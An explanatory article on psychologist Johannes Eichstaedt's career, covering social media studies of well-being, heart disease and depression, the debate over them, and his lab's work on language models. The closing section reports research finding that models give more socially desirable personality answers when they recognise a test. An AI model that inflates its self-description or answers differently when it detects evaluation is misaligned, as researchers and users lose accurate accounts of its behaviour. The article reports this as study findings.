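# Johannes Eichstaedt: career and research, from the World Well-Being Project to Stanford

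## Who is Johannes Eichstaedt, and how did he get from particle physics to Stanford?

Johannes C. Eichstaedt is a computational social scientist at Stanford University who studies people and societies with large digital datasets and computer models. He holds linked posts as Assistant Professor (Research) of Psychology and faculty fellow of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), and he directs the Computational Psychology and Well-Being Lab. In his earlier research, he and his colleagues used natural language processing (NLP), computer methods for analysing human language, to estimate people's happiness and health from their social media posts. His recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. He is mainly interested in their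 use in mental health care, and he co-directs CREATE, a federally funded Stanford centre that builds and tests LLM tools for treating post-traumatic stress disorder.

### From physics to positive psychology

Eichstaedt earned his first degree, in physics and philosophy, from King's College London in 2009 and a master's in particle physics from the University of Chicago in 2010, according to his departmental biography, Stanford University's *Johannes C. Eichstaedt*. He then left particle physics. In a May 2022 profile, Stanford HAI's *Johannes Eichstaedt* (2022), he traced the decision to a moment at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, when he was looking at the particle accelerator and felt that neither the work nor the setting suited him. He said, "I cared more about people than I did about particles." The profile dates this to "a decade ago", which must be approximate, since he had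 finished another master's degree in a different field by 2012. *The language of the internet* (Bainbridge, 2016) had earlier quoted him saying he "didn't much care for working in a particle accelerator".

He wanted work that might matter to a lot of people. He told Stanford HAI that he chose psychology because it connects other fields, including cognitive science, sociology, public health and economics. He was drawn to positive psychology, the branch that studies well-being and what makes life go well. The University of Pennsylvania (Penn) was a natural place to learn it. Martin Seligman, one of the field's leading figures, directs Penn's Positive Psychology Center, which describes itself in its annual report (2018) as the world's leading centre for the subject. Eichstaedt took Penn's Master of Applied Positive Psychology in 2011 and stayed for a doctorate with Seligman as his adviser.

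### The World Well-Being Project

His final project for the 2011 degree, *Unobtrusively Measuring the Well-Being of Entire Nations*, describes the research group he would work with for the next decade, the World Well-Being Project (WWBP) at Seligman's centre. Governments were starting to treat citizens' well-being as a policy goal alongside economic growth, and they needed a way to measure it. Eichstaedt (2011) set out how the WWBP planned to do this using text that people had written for other reasons.

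The group planned to look for signs of well-being in what people posted on Facebook, Twitter and blogs, and in what they typed into Google. It based the search on PERMA, Seligman's model of well-being, which has five elements: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Results for a whole population would give an inexpensive, almost real-time measure that could show differences between places and over time. By the time Eichstaedt wrote, the group had built the computing infrastructure for its very large databases and had some preliminary results and, in the words of the abstract, "complications".

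Later, as a postdoc, he described the project's aim more simply in a radio interview for the business school's publication Knowledge at Wharton. The aim was to find out "what people's lives are like without ever having to ask them". He argued that measuring well-being would do some good because people want to live among happy people, so once reliable scores exist, market forces will reward the places that do well. This claim about the benefits is the weaker part of his case, and he qualified it in the same interview by saying that what becomes of the data depends on who cares about it and why. His example was a state with a single health insurer, which would have a financial reason to stop people's stress from turning into smoking, diabetes or heart disease. Where nobody has such a reason, a map of well-being may change very little.

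The project needed skills that no one member had. Seligman supplied the psychological theory and an institutional home. Lyle Ungar, a professor of computer and information science at Penn with a doctorate from MIT, worked on machine learning and on finding patterns in large bodies of text. H. Andrew Schwartz brought the language analysis. He had finished a computer science doctorate at the University of Central Florida in 2011 on how computers can learn word meanings from the Web. On an early team page, Positive Health Research's *World Well-Being Project*, Eichstaedt described his specialities as measuring the psychological states of large populations, displaying them with methods borrowed from physics, and using them to predict outcomes such as heart disease and crime. Two postdoctoral psychologists, Gregory Park and Margaret Kern, added expertise in quantitative methods and health across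 the lifespan.

Sources differ on who founded the group. The early team page says Eichstaedt "founded" it and credits no one else. Nearly all later accounts say "co-founded", including his own website, *Computational Psychology*. Knowledge at Wharton names Seligman as the other founder. His institute's staff page, Stanford HAI's *Johannes Eichstaedt*, says he "co-founded and led" the group. "Co-founded" fits the rest of the record best. In 2011 Eichstaedt was a master's student, and the project was part of Seligman's centre. Its principal grant also went to Seligman. Templeton Religion Trust's *The World Well-Being Project* records an award of $3,835,702 to him at Penn, running from July 2014 to December 2018. Eichstaedt may well have led much of the daily work, but Seligman was formally responsible for the money.

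The group grew quickly. In November 2013 The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Are you introverted or neurotic?* reported that it had about 15 faculty, students and staff, and that Google's work on search queries and flu had been a large part of the inspiration. Penn CIS's *Measuring the World’s Well-Being* lists Raina Merchant and Brenda Curtis, both from medicine, as collaborators alongside Ungar and Seligman. By the time of the Wharton interview, the researchers had collected 37 billion tweets, made an interactive map of well-being in US counties, and started projects in Spain, Mexico and Britain. Twitter had become their preferred source by then. Eichstaedt explained that tweets are public, so researchers can collect them in bulk without recruiting or paying people or asking for individual consent.

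Schwartz later moved to Stony Brook University in New York State, and part of the World Well-Being Project moved with him. The project's website now lists two bases, the Positive Psychology Center at Penn and the Human Language Analysis Lab at Stony Brook. Eichstaedt's Stanford biography describes it as a consortium of psychology and computer science labs across four universities. In 2022 he said that 30 to 40 people were working on its research.

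### Doctorate and postdoctoral years at Penn

Eichstaedt received an M.A. in psychology in 2013 and a Ph.D. in 2017, and did clinical training alongside his research. His dissertation, *Predicting And Characterizing The Health Of Individuals And Communities Through Language Analysis* (2017), used language from Facebook and Twitter to predict depression and deaths from heart disease. His present work is about therapy, and he came to it with some clinical experience.

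While still a student, he joined the first class of Emerging Leaders in Science & Society, a programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). It was a competitive fellowship for graduate and professional students rather than an honorary title, although his biographies say that the association "elected" him in 2014. According to Penn Today's *Four Penn Students Named Emerging Leaders in Science and Society Fellows*, there were 16 fellows, from Penn, Stanford, Purdue and the University of Washington. They committed to a year from January 2014 and worked in teams drawn from several campuses, on either health and well-being or energy and education, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn named founding partner in science fellowship* (2013) reported.

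After his doctorate he stayed at Seligman's centre. Its May 2018 report lists him as a postdoctoral fellow on the WWBP grant, one of seven staff, with Anneke Buffone as lead research scientist. He was also a Senior Research Associate there, according to his Stanford HAI staff page. The project continued at Penn after he left in 2020. That year it released a map of well-being by US county during the COVID-19 pandemic, based on census data and billions of tweets, according to the Positive Psychology Center's *PPC Annual Report FY20* (2020).

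### The Stanford appointment

Eichstaedt has been on the Stanford faculty since 2020, in a joint appointment between the psychology department and Stanford HAI. The HAI half of the appointment came through the institute's new Junior Fellows Program, which brings early-career scholars to Stanford as assistant professors to do AI research across disciplines. He was the program's first appointee, according to the 2020–21 annual report (Stanford HAI, 2022). His full title is Ram and Vijay Shriram HAI Faculty Fellow. The institute's previous report lists Ram Shriram as a member of its advisory council (Stanford HAI, 2021). The second junior fellow, Hariharan Subramonyam, who studies how people and AI systems work together, received the same title along with a research professorship in the Graduate School of Education.

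The "(Research)" in the other title places Eichstaedt outside Stanford's tenure line, whose members can earn a permanent post. *Chapter 2* of Stanford's faculty handbook, which covers appointments, limits an assistant professor (research) to six years in that rank, including renewals. The appointment normally lasts only while grants or contracts pay for the salary and the research. Research professors belong to the Academic Council, as tenure-line professors do. The handbook lets them drop "(Research)" in everyday use, which explains why several of Eichstaedt's biographies call him simply an assistant professor. Six years from 2020 would end in 2026, but the university allows exceptions, so his own term may not end then.

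Funding therefore counts for a lot in a post like this, and his official biographies give several totals for it. They measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| $3.9 million | Money the WWBP has attracted since 2011 | Stanford HAI staff page, undated |
| $6.6 million | Research funding Eichstaedt has raised | INSEAD biography, as of January 2026 |
| $11 million | The CREATE centre, which he co-directs | Stanford biography, as of June 2026 |

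The first is probably out of date or incomplete. Seligman's Templeton grant alone is almost that large, and the project also lists the National Institutes of Health and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation as funders. Counts of his publications have risen too, from more than 50 in 2021 to more than 85 in the January 2026 biography and more than 100 in the June one.

His lab has changed its subject since he set it up. The 2022 profile is entirely about social media and public health, covering work on depression among Black Americans after the murder of George Floyd, work on social distancing during the pandemic, and a plan with Russ Altman, a Stanford bioengineer, to track the opioid epidemic through drug-related language online. By April 2026, one of the lab's main directions was studying the conditions under which LLMs can safely deliver psychotherapy and well-being programmes, according to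 his biography at the centre, Stanford CREATE's *Johannes Eichstaedt*.

The staff reflect that change. On 17 November 2026, the page of the Computational Psychology and Well-Being Lab listed two researchers with clinical doctorates. Elizabeth Stade, a research scientist and licensed psychologist, studies LLMs for psychological assessment and treatment. Clare Beatty, a postdoctoral fellow, works on widening access to evidence-based care and on the safety of the tools. Shashanka Subrahmanya, a doctoral student, and Samuel Campione, a data scientist, work on machine learning and computational methods. The other research staff are two clinical research coordinators, Shreya Singhvi, who also manages the lab, and Eric Martz, who works for CREATE. The group is small, and much of Eichstaedt's research still depends on partners elsewhere in the WWBP consortium.

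### Awards and the visit to INSEAD

Eichstaedt received two more honours soon after moving to Stanford. In 2021 the International Positive Psychology Association (IPPA) gave him and Eric Kim of the University of British Columbia its Early Career Researcher Award, for contributions to the field within ten years of the doctorate. IPPA (2021) singled out a 2020 paper in which Eichstaedt and his team compared methods of measuring well-being from social media, and mentioned that he had presented his work at the United Nations General Assembly and the OECD World Forum. In February 2022 the Association for Psychological Science named him a Rising Star, a designation for researchers in the earliest stage of their careers after the Ph.D., according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Zach Cohen and Johannes Eichstaedt named APS Rising Stars 2022* (2022). These two awards and the AAAS fellowship,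 which also recognises early-career promise, are presumably the honours from "three scientific organizations" mentioned in his Stanford biography.

Eichstaedt spent the 2025/26 academic year as a visitor at INSEAD, a business school near Paris, while keeping his Stanford appointment. INSEAD's *Johannes Eichstaedt* lists him in decision sciences, as a visiting professor in the heading and a visiting assistant professor in the text. The visit has probably ended, since the academic year is over and the lab's page in November 2026 lists only his two Stanford posts. But that page is weak evidence that he has left INSEAD, because it repeats an older biography almost word for word, and neither institution gives a date for his return. The page is better evidence that he still holds both Stanford posts.

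## What did his studies of social media language show, and how well have they held up?

The studies that made Eichstaedt known all follow roughly the same procedure. The researchers collect posts from people or places for which they also have an outcome, such as a personality score, a diagnosis or a death rate. For each person or county, software calculates how often each word and short phrase appears, as a share of all the words. It also measures how much of the text falls under each of several hundred or several thousand topics, which are clusters of words that tend to occur in the same posts. The researchers correlate each of these measures with the outcome. Then they combine the measures in one statistical model and test its predictions on people or counties that they left out when fitting it. They need this test because, among thousands of words and topics, some will correlate with any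 outcome by chance, and chance correlations usually don't hold in new cases.

### Fixed word lists and open vocabularies

Psychologists had for decades counted words using lists fixed in advance. In his 2017 dissertation, Eichstaedt called these closed-vocabulary methods and contrasted them with open-vocabulary methods, which search the data for words, phrases and topics associated with a trait or outcome. Suppose a list of negative-emotion words contains "sad", "glum" and "crying", and someone posts that she is sick of Mondays. None of the words on the list appear in her post, so it scores zero. An open-vocabulary analysis counts every common phrase, including "sick of", and will identify that phrase if anxious people use it more than others do.

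Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, analysed 700 million words, phrases and topic instances from the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers who had also taken personality tests. The standard traits in such tests are the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). People high in neuroticism used "sick of" and "depressed" unusually often. Some results were obvious, such as people at high elevations talking about mountains, but these are a useful check on a method that starts without a word list.

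Language is related to personality, but only modestly. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (2025) gives correlations of .28 to .42 between Big Five scores and estimates from Facebook posts, in samples of 71,000 to 75,000 people. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common. The scores and estimates share 8 to 18 per cent of their variation, which is enough to describe how groups differ but not to judge one person.

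### Twitter and heart disease

Eichstaedt, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological Language on Twitter Predicts County-Level Heart Disease Mortality*, applied the method to places. They started with 826 million tweets from June 2009 to March 2010, from a 10 per cent random sample that Twitter then offered researchers. They used the locations in people's profiles to assign 148 million of these tweets to 1,347 US counties, home to more than 88 per cent of the country's population. Their outcome was each county's age-adjusted death rate from atherosclerotic heart disease, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries.

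Counties with more angry words in their tweets had more deaths (r = .17), as did counties with more words about bad relationships (.16) or disengagement (.14). Counties with more words about engagement had fewer deaths (−.16). Topics, which are clusters of related words, had somewhat stronger correlations, up to .27 for a cluster of swear words. Most of these associations remained after the researchers controlled for income and education.

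To see how well the tweets as a whole could predict the death rates, the team fitted a model to nine-tenths of the counties, predicted the rates in the remaining tenth, and repeated this until it had predictions for every county. The comparison model used ten standard predictors: income, education, smoking, diabetes, hypertension, obesity, and the percentages of Black, Hispanic, married and female residents. Predictions from Twitter language alone correlated with the actual death rates at r = .42, compared with r = .36 for the ten predictors. Combining the two did no better than Twitter alone.

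The Twitter model's advantage over the standard predictors made the news, but it was narrow. The p-value was .049, which means that if the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty. Even the Twitter model accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation between counties. The Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Language on Twitter Tracks Rates of Coronary Heart Disease*, nonetheless promoted tweets as capturing more about heart disease risk than many traditional factors combined.

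Some newspapers went further. Brock (2018), in *Are tweets a goldmine for psychologists or just a lot of noise?*, quotes a Telegraph headline: "Angry Tweeting could increase your risk of heart disease". The study cannot support that, because each of its 1,347 data points is a county. Twitter users were also younger than the people at risk. As Eichstaedt and his co-authors wrote, "The people tweeting are not the people dying." In a county where the main factory has closed, for example, young people might complain online while older people die of heart disease after forty years of smoking. That county would add to the correlation even if every angry tweeter had a healthy heart. Eichstaedt told The Pennsylvania Gazette, in *A Twitter Eclipse of the Heart*, that the methods "can't tell you who will die from heart disease". His team suggested that tweets reflect the economic, physical and psychological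 environment that a community shares.

### Brown and Coyne's objections

Nick Brown and James Coyne of the University of Groningen thought the study overstated its findings. In *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?* (2018), they reproduced the original numbers from the team's data and code, then tested what they meant.

They first repeated the analysis with suicide in place of heart disease. They argued that if tweets reveal a community's state of mind, they should be linked at least as closely to suicide as to heart disease. In the 741 counties with enough data, the link was reversed, and counties with angrier tweets had fewer suicides. They also split the original counties into a northern and a southern half. The correlations with heart disease became stronger in the north and mostly disappeared in the south. The table shows both results for the six word lists that human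 raters had judged most accurate. The figures for the two halves are adjusted for income and education.

| Word list | Heart disease, all counties | Heart disease, north | Heart disease, south | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | .17 | .24 | −.02 | −.17 |
| Negative relationships | .16 | .16 | .06 | −.10 |
| Negative emotions | .10 | .11 | .03 | −.10 |
| Disengagement | .14 | .17 | −.01 | .01 |
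| Positive emotions | −.11 | −.17 | .08 | .06 |
| Engagement | −.16 | −.19 | .04 | −.03 |

They also questioned the quality of the data. Recorded death rates from this form of heart disease differed almost fourteen-fold between counties, against about threefold for cancer, so doctors in different places may fill in death certificates differently. The disease also takes decades to develop, and people move in that time. The mortality database leaves out counties with fewer than ten such deaths a year, which biases the sample towards places with high rates. In small counties, a few prolific users could dominate the results. One swear word and its variants appeared 9,271 times in tweets from Montgomery County, New York, and nine times in those from Jefferson County, Washington. Twitter had also apparently filtered out some racial slurs before releasing the sample, which left a gap in the study's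 data on hostile language.

Brown and Coyne also found an inconsistency in how the team handled its word lists. Words about good relationships had at first correlated with more heart disease, the opposite of what the team expected. "Love" made up more than a third of the uses, and when the team read a sample of the tweets, they found that people mostly wrote about loving things, not each other. They dropped the word, and the correlation fell to almost nothing. Brown and Coyne pointed out that "hate", which the team had kept, made up an even larger share of the bad-relationships list, 42 per cent. When they dropped it, that list's correlation with heart disease fell from .11 to about zero.

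Eichstaedt's team responded in March 2018 with a preprint, *More Evidence that Twitter Language Predicts Heart Disease*. According to Brock, it included a new analysis of a larger and more recent set of tweets, which again outperformed a model built on traditional demographic measures. The team also showed that suicide rates are higher in rural and high-altitude counties. When they controlled for both factors, the correlations between suicide and language disappeared, while those for heart disease hardly changed. They proposed using the number of mentally unhealthy days that residents report in surveys as a better test of a county's state of mind. This number correlated with Twitter language in the same directions as heart disease did, and about as strongly.

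PeerJ, which published the critique, invited Eichstaedt to write a signed review, and the exchange became heated. In *Response to Rebuttal Letter*, Eichstaedt accused the critics of smearing his findings by analogy with "their own shoddy analysis". But his main argument was serious. He said that errors in the data should make it harder to predict counties the model has never seen, so a model that still predicts them must have picked up something real. The editor largely agreed, and judged the evidence stronger for heart disease than for suicide, according to PeerJ's *Review History* (2018). Brown and Coyne had to change their conclusions and a title that began "No Evidence".

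The editor was right about the title, because tweets do predict county heart disease rates. The critics reproduced the result, and the original team repeated it on new data. The team also largely answered the suicide objection. Brown and Coyne replied that they had never believed in the suicide correlations and had meant to show how easily spurious ones arise when there are many imprecise measurements to choose from. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the heart disease correlations are spurious too.

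Eichstaedt's argument about errors holds for random errors but not for regional bias. A random draw of counties puts neighbours in both the group used to fit the model and the group used to test it. The highest death rate that Brown and Coyne cite is in Richmond County, New York. If New York doctors are quicker to write "heart disease" on a certificate, and New Yorkers also tweet in a distinctive way, a model can predict well by identifying which counties are in New York. The suicide data hint at this, since a topic with the words "game", "Yankees" and "win" was associated with low suicide rates (r = −.32). The north–south split, which Eichstaedt himself called an open research question, points to the same weakness. The problem with "hate" is less damaging because the overall prediction does not depend on any single word list, but it is a good reason not to read much into individual lists.

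### Depression in medical records

The second major study avoided the county problem by linking each person's posts to their own medical record. For *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues recruited patients in the emergency department of a large city hospital. Over 26 months they approached 11,224 people. Of these, 2,903 agreed to share their medical records and social media, and 1,175 were able to log in to Facebook. Only 114 patients had both a recorded diagnosis of depression and at least 500 words of posts from before it. The researchers matched each of them with five patients without a depression diagnosis, to imitate the rate of depression in the population, for a final sample of 683. About three-quarters were women, 70 per cent were Black, and the average age was 30.

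Patients who later received a diagnosis wrote more about tears, loneliness, pain and hospitals. They also used "I", "me" and "my" more often, which fits earlier research on depression and self-focus. The model that combined all the language reached an AUC of .69, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with a diagnosis higher than one without. Chance would be .50 and a perfect score 1. A model using only age, sex and race reached .57. In a smaller group of 307 patients, predictions from posts in the six months before the diagnosis reached .72, while those from posts that stopped three months before it reached .62.

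Researchers prefer this measure to plain accuracy because most patients do not have depression. An algorithm that classified nobody as depressed would be right 85 per cent of the time, Eichstaedt explained in Newswise's *Linguistic red flags from Facebook posts can predict future depression diagnoses*.

For an individual patient, .69 is not very informative. As an illustration, assume that the scores of depressed patients and other patients follow bell curves of equal width, and that a hospital sets the cut-off so that the model is equally accurate for both groups. Among 600 patients, of whom 100 are depressed, the model would correctly flag about 64 and wrongly flag about 180. A flagged patient would have roughly a one-in-four chance of being depressed, up from one in six. That might justify a follow-up questionnaire, the sort of use the researchers had in mind, but not a diagnosis.

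Eichstaedt and his co-authors also reported that the model was about as accurate as screening questionnaires. The comparison is shaky, because the questionnaire figures came from a separate study of 1,551 elderly people. The claim to predict depression three months ahead refers to three months before it appeared in the hospital's records, and some of these patients were probably already ill.

Later studies support the basic finding but do not make it much more useful for individuals. In *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, Merchant, Asch and colleagues (2019) found that the Facebook language of 999 patients improved on demographic predictions for 18 of 21 groups of conditions. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* used clinically confirmed diagnoses instead of the medical record codes that weakened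 the 2018 study. Its algorithms could identify people with schizophrenia-spectrum and mood disorders from Facebook activity more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalisation. But in *Head versus heart*, Liu, Ungar and colleagues (2022) found that age and gender alone predicted people's depression scores with r = .25, and that adding an analysis of their Facebook posts by BERT, an early language model, raised this only to .32.

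### Consent and privacy

Everyone in the hospital study had agreed to take part, whereas the county studies used public tweets without asking the people who wrote them. The need for consent limited the hospital sample. Only about one in ten of the patients the researchers approached connected a Facebook account, and those who did may differ from those who refused.

Eichstaedt and colleagues warned that an algorithm like theirs could turn ordinary posts into protected health information, which carries a legal expectation of privacy. They wanted clear rules on who may see such data and for what purpose. They also expected that people might write differently if they thought someone was analysing their posts, which would be a problem for both the method and the people. They released only averages for the main language measures and kept the posts and medical records private. Privacy International,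 a campaign group, added the study to its collection of examples in *Researchers attempt to predict depression from Facebook posts*.

Eichstaedt has argued for going ahead with such screening. In a 2021 policy brief, Stanford HAI's *AI Enabled Depression Prediction Using Social Media*, he estimated that more than 30 million people in the US may need mental health care and not receive it. On its Stanford research page, his lab also argues that since companies already use people's online behaviour to sell them things, it could be used for public health too. The unmet need is a strong reason to look for better screening. The comparison with marketing is weaker, because an advertiser's wrong guess wastes some money, while one about depression could do real harm if it reached an employer or an insurer.

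### From yearly snapshots to weekly estimates

At Stanford, Eichstaedt turned to changes over time. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a study in PNAS that used large national surveys, rather than tweets, to measure how the US population was affected by the murder of George Floyd, a Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer killed in May 2020. Anger and sadness rose to unprecedented levels, far above those of the early pandemic, according to the Stanford lab's summary. Symptoms of depression and anxiety also rose sharply, particularly among Black Americans. *Say their names*, a separate analysis of Twitter, also found a drop in mood. The least happy day in its 12-year sample of tweets was 31 May 2020, six days after Floyd's death. The agreement between surveys and tweets is encouraging, and comparing a population with itself a week earlier avoids many of the problems of comparing New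 York with Mississippi.

Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media*, built a system to do this for individual counties. They used about a billion tweets by 2 million users with known locations to estimate levels of depression and anxiety for each county and week. Official surveys usually give one figure per state and year. The estimates had moderate to strong associations with survey results where these were available, and the depression estimate rose by 23 per cent after major public events. The estimates were also more consistent across places and weeks than the surveys, but consistent estimates can still be wrong, so the agreement with surveys is better evidence that they are accurate.

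The lab also improved its method by treating each county as a group of users instead of a collection of tweets, so that a few prolific posters count for less. This change addressed one of Brown and Coyne's complaints and made predictions of well-being noticeably more accurate when checked against Gallup surveys. It also lets the researchers reweight users to resemble the county's population. *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures* (Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023) reviews this correction.

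In 2018 Eichstaedt left open whether Twitter language is linked to heart disease in particular or only to some factor behind most diseases. "We haven't cracked that nut," he told Brock. Later work on opioids favours the second answer. Giorgi, Yaden and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting U.S. county opioid poisoning mortality from multi-modal social media*, found that language from 1.5 billion tweets predicted opioid deaths better than socio-demographic factors or access to healthcare did. The warning signs included negative emotions and boredom, much as they had for heart disease, and the lab attributes most of the predictive power to general markers of despair in a community. A health department could still use such a measure to decide which counties need attention, but not to predict which disease to expect there.

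It would be much harder to start this research today. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended academic researchers' free access to its data and began charging high prices for data in bulk. Facebook had already restricted what outside apps could collect after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. The early models mostly counted words and short phrases, whereas LLMs take the surrounding text into account and can estimate personality without first being fitted to thousands of test scores. Researchers can also ask people to describe their mood in their own words and have a language model score the answers, as in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*. This requires asking people about their lives, which the project had originally hoped to avoid, but it makes consent much simpler.

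## What has he found about how language models present themselves, judge people and persuade them?

Eichstaedt's early studies used computers to estimate people's personalities from their writing. Once LLMs could answer questions in ordinary language, his lab also began giving personality tests to the models.

### Personality tests for language models

People often answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good. Psychologists call this social desirability bias, and it affects answers about drug use and earnings as well as personality. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues looked for the same bias in LLMs in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, published in PNAS Nexus in December 2024. The study came out of Eichstaedt's lab. Aadesh Salecha, a master's student in computer science, was the first author, and Eichstaedt was the last, a position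 that usually goes to the senior researcher.

Nobody knows a model's "true" personality, so the researchers compared each model's answers under different conditions. The model rated how well each of 100 statements from a standard Big Five personality questionnaire described it, on a scale from 1 to 5. In one condition, each statement came in a new chat, so the model had no access to its earlier answers. In others, the model received up to 20 statements at once. A personality test is easy to recognize from 20 statements about things like enjoying parties, but hard to recognize from one. If only the content of each statement affected the answer, the number of statements given at once would make no difference.

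GPT-4's scores changed greatly as the batch grew from one statement to 20. Its scores for extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness rose by about 0.75 points on average, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. All five scores moved in the direction most people would prefer for themselves. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary.

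If scores follow a bell curve, a person who starts in the middle and moves up by 1.20 standard deviations goes from the 50th percentile to the 88th. Salecha used a similar comparison in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), describing an average person who is suddenly in the 90th percentile for extraversion. The same change in score would move someone who started at the 84th percentile up only 15 percentile points, to the 99th. The shift looks more modest on the five-point scale. Each trait has 20 statements, so a rise of 0.75 is equivalent to choosing the next answer up, such as 4 instead of 3, on 15 of them.

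All eight models showed the bias. The table gives the average shift when the batch grew from one statement to ten.

| Model | Shift in points (scale of 1 to 5) | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
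| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The researchers concluded that larger and more recent models are more biased. That is true within the OpenAI, Claude and Llama families, but the study tested only two or three models from each, and Claude 3 Opus shifted much less than GPT-4 despite being newer.

Other results link the shift to recognising the test. The team showed the models five random statements and asked where they came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, while PaLM 2 managed 55 per cent and GPT-3.5 45 per cent. The models that were better at this also tended to shift more. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test but showed it only one statement at a time, its answers became more desirable by about as much as if it had seen five together.

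The team also tried to remove the effect. Shuffling the statements, paraphrasing them or changing how much randomness the models used made little difference. Since paraphrasing did not remove the effect, the models were probably not repeating memorised answers to a famous questionnaire. Only rewording the statements so that agreement counts against the trait (reverse-coding) helped. With every statement reversed, GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54.

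That drop seems more likely to come from GPT-4 responding differently to negated sentences than from it agreeing with more statements when it sees many at once. If it were agreeing more, wording every statement positively should have enlarged the shift, but the shift stayed about the same, at 1.15.

### Where the bias might come from

Eichstaedt told Stanford HAI that this behaviour appears in the models' training text and that human feedback then reinforces it. This feedback comes late in training, when people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. He said nobody had told the models how to answer a personality survey. A general tendency to give likeable answers could still carry over to these surveys.

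He qualified this explanation with "we think", and the experiment does not test it, because the researchers compared finished models with one another rather than the same model before and after the feedback step. In Dolan (2025), *Scientists shocked to find AI’s social desirability bias “exceeds typical human standards”*, Eichstaedt and Salecha acknowledged this limitation and called for research into which stage of development amplifies the bias.

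A later study, *Social Bias or Social Desirability* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), gave eleven models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, how likely they would be to hire someone or whether a worker's wage was fair. About 500 people per task rated the same kinds of descriptions. Some of the models were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had been further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned models rated marginalised groups more favourably than people did, and the researchers found socially desirable answers to be particularly strong in these models. This fits Eichstaedt's explanation, but the models were judging others rather than describing themselves, and instruction tuning can involve several steps besides human feedback.

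### What newer models do

The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old. The closest thing to a repeat is *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026). In April 2025, Andrew O'Malley of the University of St Andrews had four OpenAI models play a random member of the public and fill in questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. The models saw the questions either one at a time or all at once. In 14 of the 16 pairings of model and questionnaire, they gave healthier answers when they saw all the questions at once. GPT-4o mini's average depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27.

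Some results complicate the claim that bigger models are more biased. GPT-4o mini, a small model, had the largest shifts on anxiety and depression, but it reported more drinking rather than less when it saw all the questions. O'Malley also points out that a longer prompt could change the answers for other reasons, such as by encouraging more clinical language or pulling answers towards the middle of the scale. The single-statement test by Salecha's team partly counters this objection, because GPT-4's answers shifted without a long list of questions.

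In O'Malley's figures, models that saw one question at a time had average scores indicating moderate to severe anxiety and depression. The average depression score in the general population is about 3, so the "biased" answers, though still too gloomy, were closer to those of real people. A shift toward more desirable answers therefore doesn't always make them less accurate, and answers to isolated questions are a poor baseline for what a model would say without the bias.

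Other recent work compares models with people but does not vary the number of questions. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 scored above the human average for conscientiousness (4.69 out of 5, against 3.55) and below it for neuroticism (2.11, against 3.04). Its extraversion score of 3.10 was slightly below the human average and well below GPT-3.5's 3.78. In a study described in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality*, seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, presented themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 human participants did.

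Social desirability bias would produce profiles like these, but so would an accurate self-description. Developers try to make assistants careful, helpful and calm, and a model that behaves that way should score high on conscientiousness. Observing models' behaviour could show which explanation is right, and Eichstaedt suggested doing this with games from behavioural economics, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. *The Personality Illusion* compared models' self-reports with their behaviour and found that the two diverged. Overall, the later studies support the basic finding in models as recent as early 2025, but give little support to the idea that the bias grows with every generation.

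### Using models in place of survey respondents

Some researchers want to use LLMs in place of human survey respondents because simulated respondents are cheap and fast. Eichstaedt told Stanford HAI that early studies using this approach had replicated the results of human experiments fairly well. Based on his own lab's result, however, a simulated population may look more sociable and less anxious than the real one, and the size of the error may depend on an arbitrary choice such as how many questions the researcher puts in each prompt.

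Salecha's team recommended reverse-coded questions as the simplest remedy and checks against human data as the most effective. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tried several remedies on questions from a large US election survey. They gave three models the profiles of 5,441 imaginary respondents, with details such as age, race and party, and compared the models' answers with those of real participants. Reverse-coding had mixed results, and asking the models to be sincere did not reliably help. Asking in neutral terms what "this respondent" would think, instead of "what do you think", brought two of the three models closer to the human answers. But most of the improvements did not generalise beyond the study's ten questions. The socially desirable answer was always the more left-leaning one, so some of the apparent bias may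 be political.

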